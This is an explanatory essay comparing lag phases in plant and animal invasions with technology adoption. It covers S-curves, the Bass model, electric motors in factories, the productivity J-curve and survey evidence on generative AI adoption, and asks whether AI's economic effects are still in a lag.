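# Lag phases before rapid spread in biological invasions and technology, and what they mean for AI forecasts

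## What a lag phase is and how it differs from slow early growth

In ecology, a lag phase is a period of little or slow spread after a species is introduced, followed by faster spread. Botanists first recorded the sycamore in the United Kingdom in 1613, and Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase while they explore suitable climates* that it took another 320 years to start spreading fast. Technologies can follow a similar pattern. Alexander Bain patented a fax machine in 1843, but faxing caught on only in the 1980s, as Thean notes in an interview with the historian Jonathan Coopersmith. Artificial intelligence may be in a lag phase now, may already have left one, or may spread gradually without a sudden acceleration.

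Figures on AI use may not settle the matter by themselves, because quite different histories can leave the same flat line on a chart.

### Lag phase, takeoff and S-curve

Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens note in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases* that ecologists seldom define "lag phase" precisely, and usually use it to mean a period of negligible or slow range expansion before a more rapid increase. A glossary from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, defines it more strictly as a period of little or no growth between an organism's introduction and the start of exponential growth. A population that grows exponentially from its first day has no lag phase under the stricter definition, but might have one under the looser usage.

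Takeoff is the point at which slow spread becomes rapid. The term comes from marketing research. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied new kinds of household goods and found that sales tend to jump at takeoff, by more than 400% on average. A product with tiny sales can triple them without taking off, so Golder and Tellis set a threshold that requires a larger percentage increase when existing sales are smaller.

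An S-curve describes adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near saturation. In *Time for a Change*, Grübler finds this pattern in the spread of things as different as Cistercian monasteries and cars. American canals are one of the clearest examples. The network grew fastest in 1835 and reached its maximum of 4,053 miles in 1851. It took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of that length.

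Grübler fits the canal data with the logistic equation, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users (or plants, or miles of canal) at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, and $r$ is the growth rate when $N$ is very small. Dividing both sides by $N$ gives the proportional growth rate, $r(1 - N/K)$. At the start, when $N/K$ is close to zero, that rate is almost exactly $r$. At half the ceiling it has fallen to $r/2$, and near the ceiling it approaches zero. In proportional terms, a logistic process therefore grows fastest at the beginning, so the equation contains no separate slow phase.

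What it does contain is a long stretch of small numbers. Solving the equation shows that the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about $4.4/r$ years, and the climb from 0.01% to 1% takes about $4.6/r$. Every logistic curve thus spends slightly longer getting from one part in ten thousand to one part in a hundred than it spends on the whole visible rise. At the canals' pace that would be roughly 33 years. (Nobody should take the curve literally that far back: 0.01% of the canal network is less than half a mile of canal.)

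### Steady doubling and a real change of pace

Suppose that 0.01% of a population uses a technology and that use doubles every year. After seven years 1.28% use it, and after ten years 10.24%. On a chart 20 centimetres tall, with a linear axis from 0 to 100%, the line rises to about two and a half millimetres in the first seven years and to about two centimetres by year ten. The growth rate is the same throughout, but most people shown that chart would say that something happened around year seven.

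Suppose a different technology starts with 1% of the population using it and grows by 3.6% a year, so that use doubles about every twenty years. In year seven something changes, and from then on use doubles every year.

| Year | Steady doubling | Slow growth, then doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.15% |
| 6 | 0.64% | 1.24% |
| 7 | 1.28% | 1.28% |
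| 8 | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| 9 | 5.12% | 5.12% |
| 10 | 10.24% | 10.24% |

From year seven the two columns are identical, and before that they never differ by more than about 1.03 percentage points, or roughly two millimetres on the same chart. The difference is easy to see on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling lifts the line by the same amount. The first technology becomes a straight line from year zero to year ten, while the second is nearly level for seven years and then bends sharply upward.

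The second technology went through a real lag: a lag phase in which the underlying growth rate is low and later rises. In a report on plant pests, the National Academies describe the same shift in an invading species as a move from low to high rates of population growth, with the doubling time getting shorter. The first technology shows only an apparent lag, a stretch that looks flat because steady proportional growth starts from a tiny base. (With a ceiling of 100% and logistic growth, its figure in year ten would be about 9.3% instead of 10.24%, which changes nothing in the comparison.)

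The logarithmic chart needs measurements from the years when the numbers were very small, but people seldom measure that early. Surveys of 5,000 people in year zero of the doubling example would find an average of 0.5 users each.

### Spread that nobody recorded

An apparent lag can also arise because observers recorded the early spread poorly. Much of what ecologists know about old plant invasions comes from herbaria, collections of dried specimens labelled with a place and a date. Botanists collected specimens as their travels and interests took them, so the number from a given year depends on both how common the plant was and how hard people were looking, known as recording effort.

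The number of specimens reflects both the plant's abundance and the collecting effort. These multiply, so their growth rates add. If the number of collectors doubles in a decade while the plant's abundance stays the same, the number of specimens doubles too, and a logarithmic chart of specimens bends upward just as it would at the end of a real lag. Hyndman and colleagues note that collectors often start looking for a species once it has a reputation as a pest, which inflates its apparent rate of increase just when a takeoff would be expected. Their correction compares the specimens of one species with the year's total for all alien plants. They call it approximate because it cannot account for a surge of interest in that one species.

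Thin early records cause a second difficulty. Yorkshire fog, a pasture grass, has only 50 specimens in the data that Hyndman and colleagues used for New Zealand's South Island, with a gap of more than six decades in which nobody collected any. They estimated a lag of 92 years when they counted each empty year as a true zero, but found no significant lag when they treated the empty years as missing data. A statistical model with a flat early segment will fit such a gap very well because there are no observations to contradict it.

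Poor recording can create a false lag, but it can also make a real one look shorter or hide it entirely. Farmers in South Africa knew the grass *Nassella trichotoma* before 1930, but the first herbarium specimen dates from 1952, so a lag counted from that specimen would leave out more than twenty years. Vander Zanden and co-authors describe "sleeper" populations that live at low numbers for years or decades until a change in the environment triggers their growth. People then commonly mistake them for new arrivals.

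### The dispute over "inherent" lags

Ecologists disagree about whether the steady-doubling technology in the table has a lag. Jeffrey Crooks and Michael Soulé argued in a 1999 book chapter that such growth does include one. The anthropologist John Hawks explains their reasoning in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* A population growing at a constant rate $r$ follows $N_t = N_0 e^{rt}$, so it adds few individuals while it is small and many once it is large. Crooks and Soulé called the early period of small increases, which occurs for purely mathematical reasons, the inherent lag.

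They found another inherent lag in geographic spread. In the standard diffusion model of dispersal, the edge of an invading population advances at a constant speed, so the radius of the occupied area grows in proportion to time and the area grows with the square of time. The invaded area therefore grows little in the early years and much more later, although the front never speeds up. They called any delay beyond these inherent effects a prolonged lag, which needed a cause, such as a change in the environment or in the invader's genes. Crooks (2005) kept this distinction between inherent and prolonged lags in *Lag times and exotic species*.

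Hyndman and colleagues "do not subscribe" to the view that exponential growth has an inherent lag. The speed at which a population spreads depends on how fast it multiplies and how far it disperses. For spread to go from slow to fast, at least one of these must change, and in steady exponential growth neither does.

The dispute is partly about a word, since both sides agree on the arithmetic. But Hyndman and colleagues' usage is better for forecasting, because nobody could date the end of an inherent lag. In the doubling example, the curve reaches one eighth of its year-ten height in year seven, and seems to turn upward at about that point. If the chart is rescaled to end at year seven, the curve reaches one eighth of its full height in year four and seems to turn upward then, so the apparent turning point depends on where the chart ends. Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Population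 growth lags in introduced species*, follow Crooks and Soulé in placing the inherent lag before the growth curve's inflection point. But an exponential curve has no inflection point, and a logistic curve reaches its own only at half the ceiling, when it is already obvious that the species has spread.

The inherent lag is more useful as a baseline. Kelly and colleagues calculated how fast 36 introduced populations of deer, wild sheep and other hoofed mammals could have grown, given the number of founders, the age at maturity, the number of young per year and the lifespan, and compared this with how fast they did grow. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska went from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.47 years against an expected 2.40. They multiplied about as fast as reindeer can, so any early period that looked slow was not a prolonged lag. One population of sika deer in the United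 States went from 5 to 300 in 42 years, doubling every 7.1 years when it could have doubled every 2.3. By this test, 17 of the 36 populations, or 47%, had a prolonged lag.

That share probably overstates the number of real lags. Of the 33 studies behind it, 28 gave only two head counts, one at the founding and one later. Two counts give an average growth rate but cannot show whether the rate changed, so a herd that grew slowly the whole time could be mistaken for one that grew slowly at first and then quickly. Growth below the biological maximum is also weak evidence of a lag, because many herds grow more slowly than that for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of food.

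### Hidden lags

The sika deer example raises the problem that matters most for a technology whose outcome is not yet known. In year six, 1.24% of the population uses the second technology in the table, and use is growing by 3.6% a year. A technology that will stay in its niche permanently could have the same two figures. Changing the graph's axes can't distinguish the two, because the growth rate of the technology that will spread has not yet risen.

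A hidden lag is a lag still under way that looks the same in present data as lasting slow growth or failure. Larkin (2012) describes weed managers as facing this problem. Since lags can last for decades, a scarce introduced plant may be harmless or may be a "sleeper weed" that will cause trouble later. Evidence has to come from something other than the plant's own growth curve, such as how often similar species have spread rapidly or whether whatever is holding this one back is going away.

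A small share alone does not suggest a hidden lag. In year six, the first technology in the table has reached only 0.64% of the population, about half the second's share, but it is doubling every year. An observer with good records could see that its growth rate is already high.

### Breadth and depth of adoption

Whether something has taken off can also depend on what people count. Kelly and colleagues separate lags in population growth from lags in geographic spread, and one can occur without the other. For *Cakile maritima*, a seashore plant introduced to Australia, Hyndman and colleagues estimated a lag of 52 years, ending in 1949, from the number of specimens collected each year. Yet during those years the plant was spreading quickly along the south coast, with specimens collected in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria.

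For technologies, the distinction that matters is between breadth and depth of adoption. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Depth is how much of users' work it does and how far they have reorganised around it. A survey question such as "Do you use it?" measures only breadth.

Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all work that a technology does. If half of all firms use it, and it does 2% of the work in those firms, then it does 1% of the work overall, assuming that users and non-users have similar amounts of work. Breadth can then only double, while depth could still rise many times over. An analyst who looked only at breadth would correctly conclude that adoption had taken off and was half finished, but could miss a lag in depth. Depth can also run ahead of breadth, as when a few firms rebuild everything around a tool that others have never tried.

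The car followed something like the first pattern. Grübler reports that the replacement of horses by cars on American roads went from 10% to 90% in only twelve years and was complete in the 1930s. At first people used cars for what they had used horses for. Later they also used them for daily commuting and for long-distance trips, where cars competed with the railways. Commuting created suburbs, which created more demand for cars. A chart of cars against horses would have shown a finished S-curve while much of this reorganisation was still to come.

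### The Bass model

Most forecasts of breadth in marketing go back to a model that Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested on eleven consumer goods. It covers first purchases only. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, present it, people who have not yet bought a product do so at a rate with two parts. The first, $p$, stands for outside influence such as advertising and stays the same however many others have bought. The second, $q$, stands for imitation and counts for more as the number of buyers grows:

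$$n(t) = \left[p + \frac{q}{K}N(t)\right]\left[K - N(t)\right]$$

Here $n(t)$ is the number of new buyers at time $t$, $N(t)$ the number who have already bought, and $K$ the number who ever will. If $p$ is zero, this becomes the logistic equation, with $q$ in place of $r$. One of the worked examples in Lilien and colleagues, a room temperature control unit, has $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.41$ and a market of 16 million units, so outside influence alone accounts for 1.6 million sales in the first year. If $p$ were 0.0001, it would account for only 1,600, and sales would stay low for years. But the basic model keeps $p$ and $q$ constant, so this slow start would be an apparent lag.

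Forecasters who use the Bass model therefore assume takeoff instead of explaining it. They fix $K$ in advance and assume that all $K$ customers will eventually buy. They also tend to estimate $p$ and $q$ from products that succeeded, which Lilien and colleagues warn will produce a favourable forecast for any new product. Golder and Tellis add that researchers in this tradition often use sales data only from takeoff onward, which leaves the flat early years out of the fit. Versions of the model in which $q$ varies over time could reproduce a real lag, but someone still has to specify when and why $q$ rises. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, reviewed the previous decade's work on how buyers influence one another, and still listed connecting growth before and after takeoff as a task for future research.

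## The case that AI's largest effects are still in a lag

People who hold this view can accept that AI is already widely adopted, because their claim is about how deeply firms use it. They argue that most firms have added AI to work still organised in the old way, and that the large gains will come only when firms redesign that work. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the AI boom will not show up in productivity data until companies stop cutting costs with AI and start building with it.

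Economists who expect such a lag usually call AI a general purpose technology, meaning one that is useful across most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Their best-known precedent is the electric motor.

### Electric motors in American factories

By 1990, computers had spread through American offices but productivity growth had stayed low, which puzzled many economists. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David replied that electricity would have looked just as disappointing in 1900, about twenty years after Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations.

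*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives electricity's share of the power that drove machinery in US manufacturing. The 1929 figure comes from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), one of the main histories of the change to electric power.

| Date | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | well under 0.5% |
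| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| During the 1920s | passes 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

In the steam-powered factories that came before electric motors, Devine writes, one engine turned a steel shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop every machine in the room. Owners built factories several floors high around the engine, History News Network notes, and ran belts through holes in the floors.

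At first, factory owners replaced only the engine. In 1895, an engineering professor visiting a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found electric motors in the basement near the old steam engines. One of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. In the next arrangement, called group drive, each cluster of machines had its own motor and short shaft.

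The last step was unit drive, a separate motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory no longer had to be tall and compact. Builders could make it a single storey, and managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done and stop one without stopping the rest. But a new layout often required a new building, and many owners had old buildings that still worked well enough. David found that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929.

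Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards, according to Devine. Output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

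The lag was in what factories gained from their motors, not in the spread of electric power itself. Electric power's share grew by at least 26% a year in the 1890s, by about 17% a year from 1899 to 1904, and by no more than about 10% a year from then until it passed one half. Its proportional growth was fastest at the start, as on an ordinary S-curve.

Some delay in productivity would have occurred even without any redesign. David points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it passes the halfway mark. A simple version of the algebra shows why. Let $s$ be the share of production that uses the new method, and let the method cut unit costs by a fraction $a$. Average cost is then $1 - as$. If $s$ follows a logistic curve with growth rate $r$, productivity grows at the rate

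$$\frac{r\,a\,s(1-s)}{1-as}$$

For a method that halves costs ($a = 0.5$), this peaks when $s$ is about 59%. The contribution at the peak is seven times what it was when $s$ was 5%, the share electricity had reached in 1899. We should therefore expect a small effect on national productivity early on, whether or not anyone later reorganises their work. The lag view also requires the gain per user to rise.

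### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives a reason why measured productivity may fall before it rises. To use a general purpose technology well, a firm has to make complementary investments, such as retraining staff, redesigning processes and writing software. National statistics count the hours and equipment that go into these investments but mostly don't count the lasting value they create as output, so measured productivity drops below its true level. Later, the new processes help to produce goods that the statistics do count. Because the processes were never recorded as capital, the extra goods appear to have required no extra input, and measured productivity rises above its true level.

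Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around AI. This costs the firm $2 million in lost output and creates an asset worth the same amount, which then yields an extra $400,000 worth of goods a year. For simplicity, labour is the only other input.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on redesign | Goods made | Measured productivity | True productivity |
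|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $10.4m | 104 | 100 |

True productivity stays at 100 because the asset counts as output in years 2 and 3 and as an input in year 4. A statistician who counted only goods and workers would report a 10% fall followed by a 16% jump. If the redesign were worth more than it cost, true productivity would rise too.

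For growth rates, with one kind of investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' formula for the error is

$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{z} - 1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I - g_K)$$

The first bracket is the value of hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment, such as spending on computers. $zI/Y$ is visible investment as a share of output, $g_I$ is the growth rate of that investment, and $g_K$ is the growth rate of the accumulated stock. If each visible dollar comes with three hidden ones, visible investment is 1% of output, and investment grows by 40% a year while the stock grows by 25%, measured productivity growth is 0.45 percentage points too low. The error disappears when investment and the stock grow at the same rate, and it changes sign once investment grows more slowly than the stock.

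Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much hidden investment in AI would explain the slowdown in US economic growth. Growth averaged 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17% from 2010 to 2017, a difference worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies were investing $26 billion to $39 billion a year in AI, so each visible dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to account for the whole shortfall in that year. They thought this plausible because earlier work had found that stock markets valued a dollar of computer equipment at up to about $12, which suggested that large hidden assets came with it. But AI spending before 2017 was too small to explain much of the slowdown. In a later abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the AI effect as "small but growing".

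In the version of their paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a much bigger effect for older technology. They estimate that counting the hidden investment around computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. But the estimate depends on share prices, so if investors overvalue technology firms, the estimate will include the excess as hidden capital.

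### What happened in factories that adopted AI early

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and a colleague (2025) looked for the J-curve inside individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, and also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and on to 2021. About 23% of plants used some AI in 2021. This AI all predated ChatGPT and was mostly predictive, such as machine vision for quality control or software that forecasts when equipment will fail.

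McElheran and colleagues estimated the early loss in three ways, each time for an increase of one standard deviation in a plant's or firm's AI use:

| Comparison | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants with more and less AI, 2021 | −1.33% |
| The same firms before and after adoption, 2012–2017 | about −2% |
| Plants whose adoption depended on having AI skills, 2021 | about −44% |

The last figure, 44%, comes from an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect productivity only by changing how much AI a plant uses. Here, the factor was whether the plant manager listed "lack of AI expertise" as an obstacle to adoption. Plants without that obstacle used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower output per worker. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use and scales it up to a full standard deviation.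 If something else about those plants explains part of the 6%, the estimate shrinks quickly. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups in which having expertise did not raise AI use, custom workshops and firms with a single plant. They found no significant productivity gap in either, which supports the method. They still warn against treating 44% as typical, since it applies to marginal adopters, about 3% of the sample. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the average business.

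The dip also had physical signs. Plants that used more AI because they had the skills to do so held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. McElheran and colleagues conclude that disruption caused a real loss and that poor measurement was not the only reason for the dip. This J-curve therefore differs somewhat from the one in the worked example.

Most of the productivity loss occurred at older plants. In plants at least 25 years old, AI adoption was associated with a decline in management routines, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and know the production targets. The loss of those routines accounted for roughly half of the productivity loss at old plants. This resembles David's account of shafts and belts, except that the old system here was a set of habits rather than equipment.

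Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster than others over those four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%, and with 0.3% more growth in sales per worker. The gain in sales per worker was far smaller than the initial productivity loss of about 2%, though the two figures measure productivity differently. It was concentrated in young firms. McElheran and colleagues' estimates imply roughly 2% extra growth in sales per worker for a firm in its first year, 0.8% for a ten-year-old firm, and none for a firm aged about 46.

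The evidence for recovery is weaker than the evidence for the dip. Firms that failed before 2021 dropped out of the comparison, and McElheran and colleagues say this part of the analysis probably still favours adopters. They also do not know when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say how long firms take to break even.

### Whether the upturn has begun

In a February 2026 opinion piece in the *Financial Times*, Brynjolfsson argued that the lag was ending, with the United States "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). The US government had revised job growth for 2025 down from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy rate. More output from barely more workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson put the increase at about 2.7% for the year, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The Decoder, which covered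 the same claim, pointed out that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that there might or might not be a J-curve, according to Fortune. Executives have also often reported little effect so far.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that productivity growth has picked up, but think the likely causes predate the spread of generative AI. They judge AI's own contribution small so far, based on analysis done mostly in June 2026. If AI were behind the pickup, one might expect productivity growth to have risen most in the industries that adopted AI most. EIG, a think tank, compared industries this way and got mixed results.

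Brynjolfsson's announcement looks premature, because one good year is limited evidence and his own model implies that official figures overstate productivity growth during a harvest phase. The J-curve is also hard to refute with national data alone. Its supporters can read slow growth as the investment phase and fast growth as the harvest, so a fair test needs either a date fixed in advance or a separate measure of the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson has at least committed to a number in a bet that depends on productivity growth in the 2020s averaging 1.8% a year, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

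### The capability overhang

A newer argument for a lag is that existing AI can do more than people use it for, a gap called a capability overhang. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote at the end of 2025 that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to use them. OpenAI made a similar case in January 2026, based partly on how much more its heaviest users get from its models than typical users do. If they are right, AI's effects could keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving now.

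Both companies sell AI and want customers to use more of it. But Carollo and colleagues, who have no such interest, also find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, even though adoption is growing fast.

What light use doesn't reveal is the reason for it. In the 2021 survey of manufacturers, 43% of plant managers named cost as an obstacle to AI, 28% could not identify a use for it, and 12% lacked the expertise. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, take such results as a sign that firms' readiness is holding AI back. A shortage of skills does fit the overhang argument. A manager who sees no use for AI might be failing to imagine one, or might be right about the AI then on offer. (The survey is also too old to say anything about today's models.)

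Deciding what a model "can" do is a more basic difficulty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues open their 2018 paper with a remark by Alexander Kleiner, who left academic robotics for the robot maker iRobot. He said that research results, including his own, had mostly come from a handful of test environments, and that he now had to build robots that would work in millions of different homes. An AI system that completes a task in a trial may still be too unreliable for a firm to depend on every day. To that extent, the overhang is a missing capability, and better training for users won't close it.

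### Whether electricity is a fair comparison

The dynamo is one of the best examples of a technology that paid off late, and people who cite it already know that it did. A single case chosen for its outcome is weak evidence of how often early disappointment leads to success.

David himself came close to making this objection. He had found that the share of factory power from motors driving individual machines and hoists grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, while computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, but he warned that such resemblances are probably coincidences. He thought the history could show that it was too soon, in 1990, to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come, or when, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

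Supporters reply that electricity is not the only case, and Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* summarises the others that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Steam power took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity figures. In the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine were developed, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year, and then from 1915 the rate of economic growth doubled for a decade. Computers are the most useful example because David compared them with electricity before anyone knew the result. American productivity growth did quicken in the late 1990s, although David noted in 2000 that many economists still suspected the upswing was temporary.

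Steam, electricity and computers address the objection that the argument rests on a single case, but they do less to address the one about hindsight. All three succeeded, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds of success for a technology whose outcome is unknown.

Another objection is that newer technologies move too fast for the comparison to hold. The economist Jack Triplett argued in 1998 that computers had become cheaper far more quickly than electricity ever did. David replied that the price of electricity had eventually fallen at similar rates. By one estimate, computer services fell in price by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. Electric power fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. More fundamentally, he argued that the speed of change in factories had depended on how fast their owners could alter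 everything else tied to the old system, not on the price of power. For AI, this means that rapid improvement in the models need not shorten the lag much, unless AI also speeds up the reorganisation.

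## Two cases against a hidden lag: AI has already taken off, or it will spread gradually

Some people think AI's surge already began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Others expect decades of gradual change, with no surge, as one industry after another adapts. The two groups disagree about how fast AI has spread so far, although both rely on the same survey.

### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

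In 1984 the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to track employment, began asking workers whether they used a computer for their jobs. Bick, Blandin and Deming copied the wording in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) to compare the two technologies. They asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and asked a similar question about use outside work. More than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answered online in August and November 2024. About a quarter had never heard of generative AI, so the researchers skipped these questions for them and counted them as non-users.

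People who fill in online surveys may be keener on technology than most. To check for this, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in their survey several months later.

Bick and colleagues then compared the technologies at similar ages, counting from the first mass-market product. They dated the personal computer (PC) from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981. They dated the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT.

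| | Generative AI, year 2 | PC, year 3 | Internet, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| At work | 27% | 25% | no data |
| Outside work | 34% | 5% | no data |

At work, generative AI had spread about as far in two years as the PC had in three. The large difference was outside work, and Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason. A PC was expensive, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, but anyone could use ChatGPT for free.

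Later figures show AI spreading even faster compared with earlier technologies. The 2026 *Management Science* version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts overall use in late 2024 at 45%, and shows AI ahead of the PC at work too. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%. Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that generative AI passed that level in about three and a half.

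AI and the PC spread at such similar rates at work that which one looks faster depends on the starting dates. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the PC look slower. Counting AI's years from 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, would make AI look slower, with 27% of workers using it after four years, against 25% using PCs after three. Counted from GPT-3, overall use of AI would still be well ahead of the PC, but only about level with the internet.

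The choice of date matters more for the question of lags, because counting from the first mass-market product leaves out the formative phase, the years of small-scale trial and improvement before a technology sells widely. In 1956, researchers at a Dartmouth College conference were already hoping for major progress in AI. The comparison can therefore rule out a long lag after the launch of ChatGPT, but not an earlier one.

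The research group Epoch AI considers this objection in *After the ChatGPT Moment* and replies that language models before about 2020 were too poor to be a sensible starting point. That seems fair for measuring how quickly people adopted a useful product. It also suggests that the quality of the models held AI back before then.

Epoch AI made a longer comparison using data on household technologies from electricity to the microwave. Technologies that eventually reached 70% of American households took about 40 years to get there around 1900 and about 17 years around 2000. If the trend continued, a technology launched in 2022 would need about 8 years to reach 10% and 13 years to reach 70%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week within two years of its launch, and 30% about six months later.

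In these data, newer technologies spread faster than older ones once they had some users, but the time they took to reach their first 10% of households did not fall over the century. That makes ChatGPT's quick start especially unusual. The sample is small, though, and the main trend leaves out every technology that stalled before reaching 70%.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), one of Anthropic's regular studies of how people use its Claude models, describes AI's speed of adoption as unprecedented. It cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. For comparison, it notes that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after reaching cities, and that PCs took about 20 years to reach most American homes.

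These comparisons exaggerate the contrast. Farms were among the last places to get electricity, and buying a computer for the home is a bigger step than using one at the office. Bick and colleagues' table comparing technologies at equal ages shows that a quarter of workers already used computers by 1984. Appel and colleagues take their internet figure from Bick and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

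Appel and colleagues think AI adoption has taken off but that much of the S-curve is still to come. They observe that new technologies are usually concentrated in a few places and a few tasks at first, and they find the same pattern in Claude use. Relative to working-age population, Israel's use was seven times the world average and Nigeria's was a fifth of it. Coding made up 36% of all use.

### Software that runs on existing devices

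The usual explanation for this speed is that people already owned the equipment. Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in Manhattan in 1882, but only about 10% of American households had an electrical connection three decades later, according to the *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association. A family could not use electricity until a company had built a power station and run a line to their street, so the number of possible customers could grow only as fast as the grid, however much people wanted electric light.

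In the Bass model, this means that $K$, the number of people who could buy, started small and rose slowly. For ChatGPT, $K$ was large from the first day. Bick and colleagues note that about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 already lived in a home with internet access. Better models reach people the same way. Epoch AI found that developers who pay to use Anthropic's models through the OpenRouter service moved almost all of that use to each new model within two months.

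This argument works well for households but less well for factories. Owners who already had electric power still had to rebuild their plants to get most of the benefit. Software delivered over the internet doesn't require laying new cables, but firms still have to reorganise their work. AI also needs some infrastructure of its own, and Epoch AI lists a shortage of computing power to run the models as a possible bottleneck.

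### Whether trying a chatbot counts as adoption

The main objection to the takeoff argument is that asking ChatGPT a question is a much smaller step than electrifying a factory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point about Bick and colleagues' survey in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the first version of the survey, about 40% of adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Buying a PC also required more commitment than using generative AI, because a PC cost far more. They argue that generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC, depending on how one measures adoption.

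Bick and colleagues' own data support part of this. Only about a third of the people who used AI at work used it every working day, and two thirds spent less than an hour on it on the days they used it.

But the objection applies to the PC as well, since a clerk who used a computer for ten minutes a week in 1984 could also have answered yes. Bick and colleagues' questions about intensity were new, so they have no matching figure for computers, and nobody can tell from this survey whether AI was ahead of or behind the PC in hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI was slower, but that is unproven. Price also matters less at work, because employers usually buy the computers.

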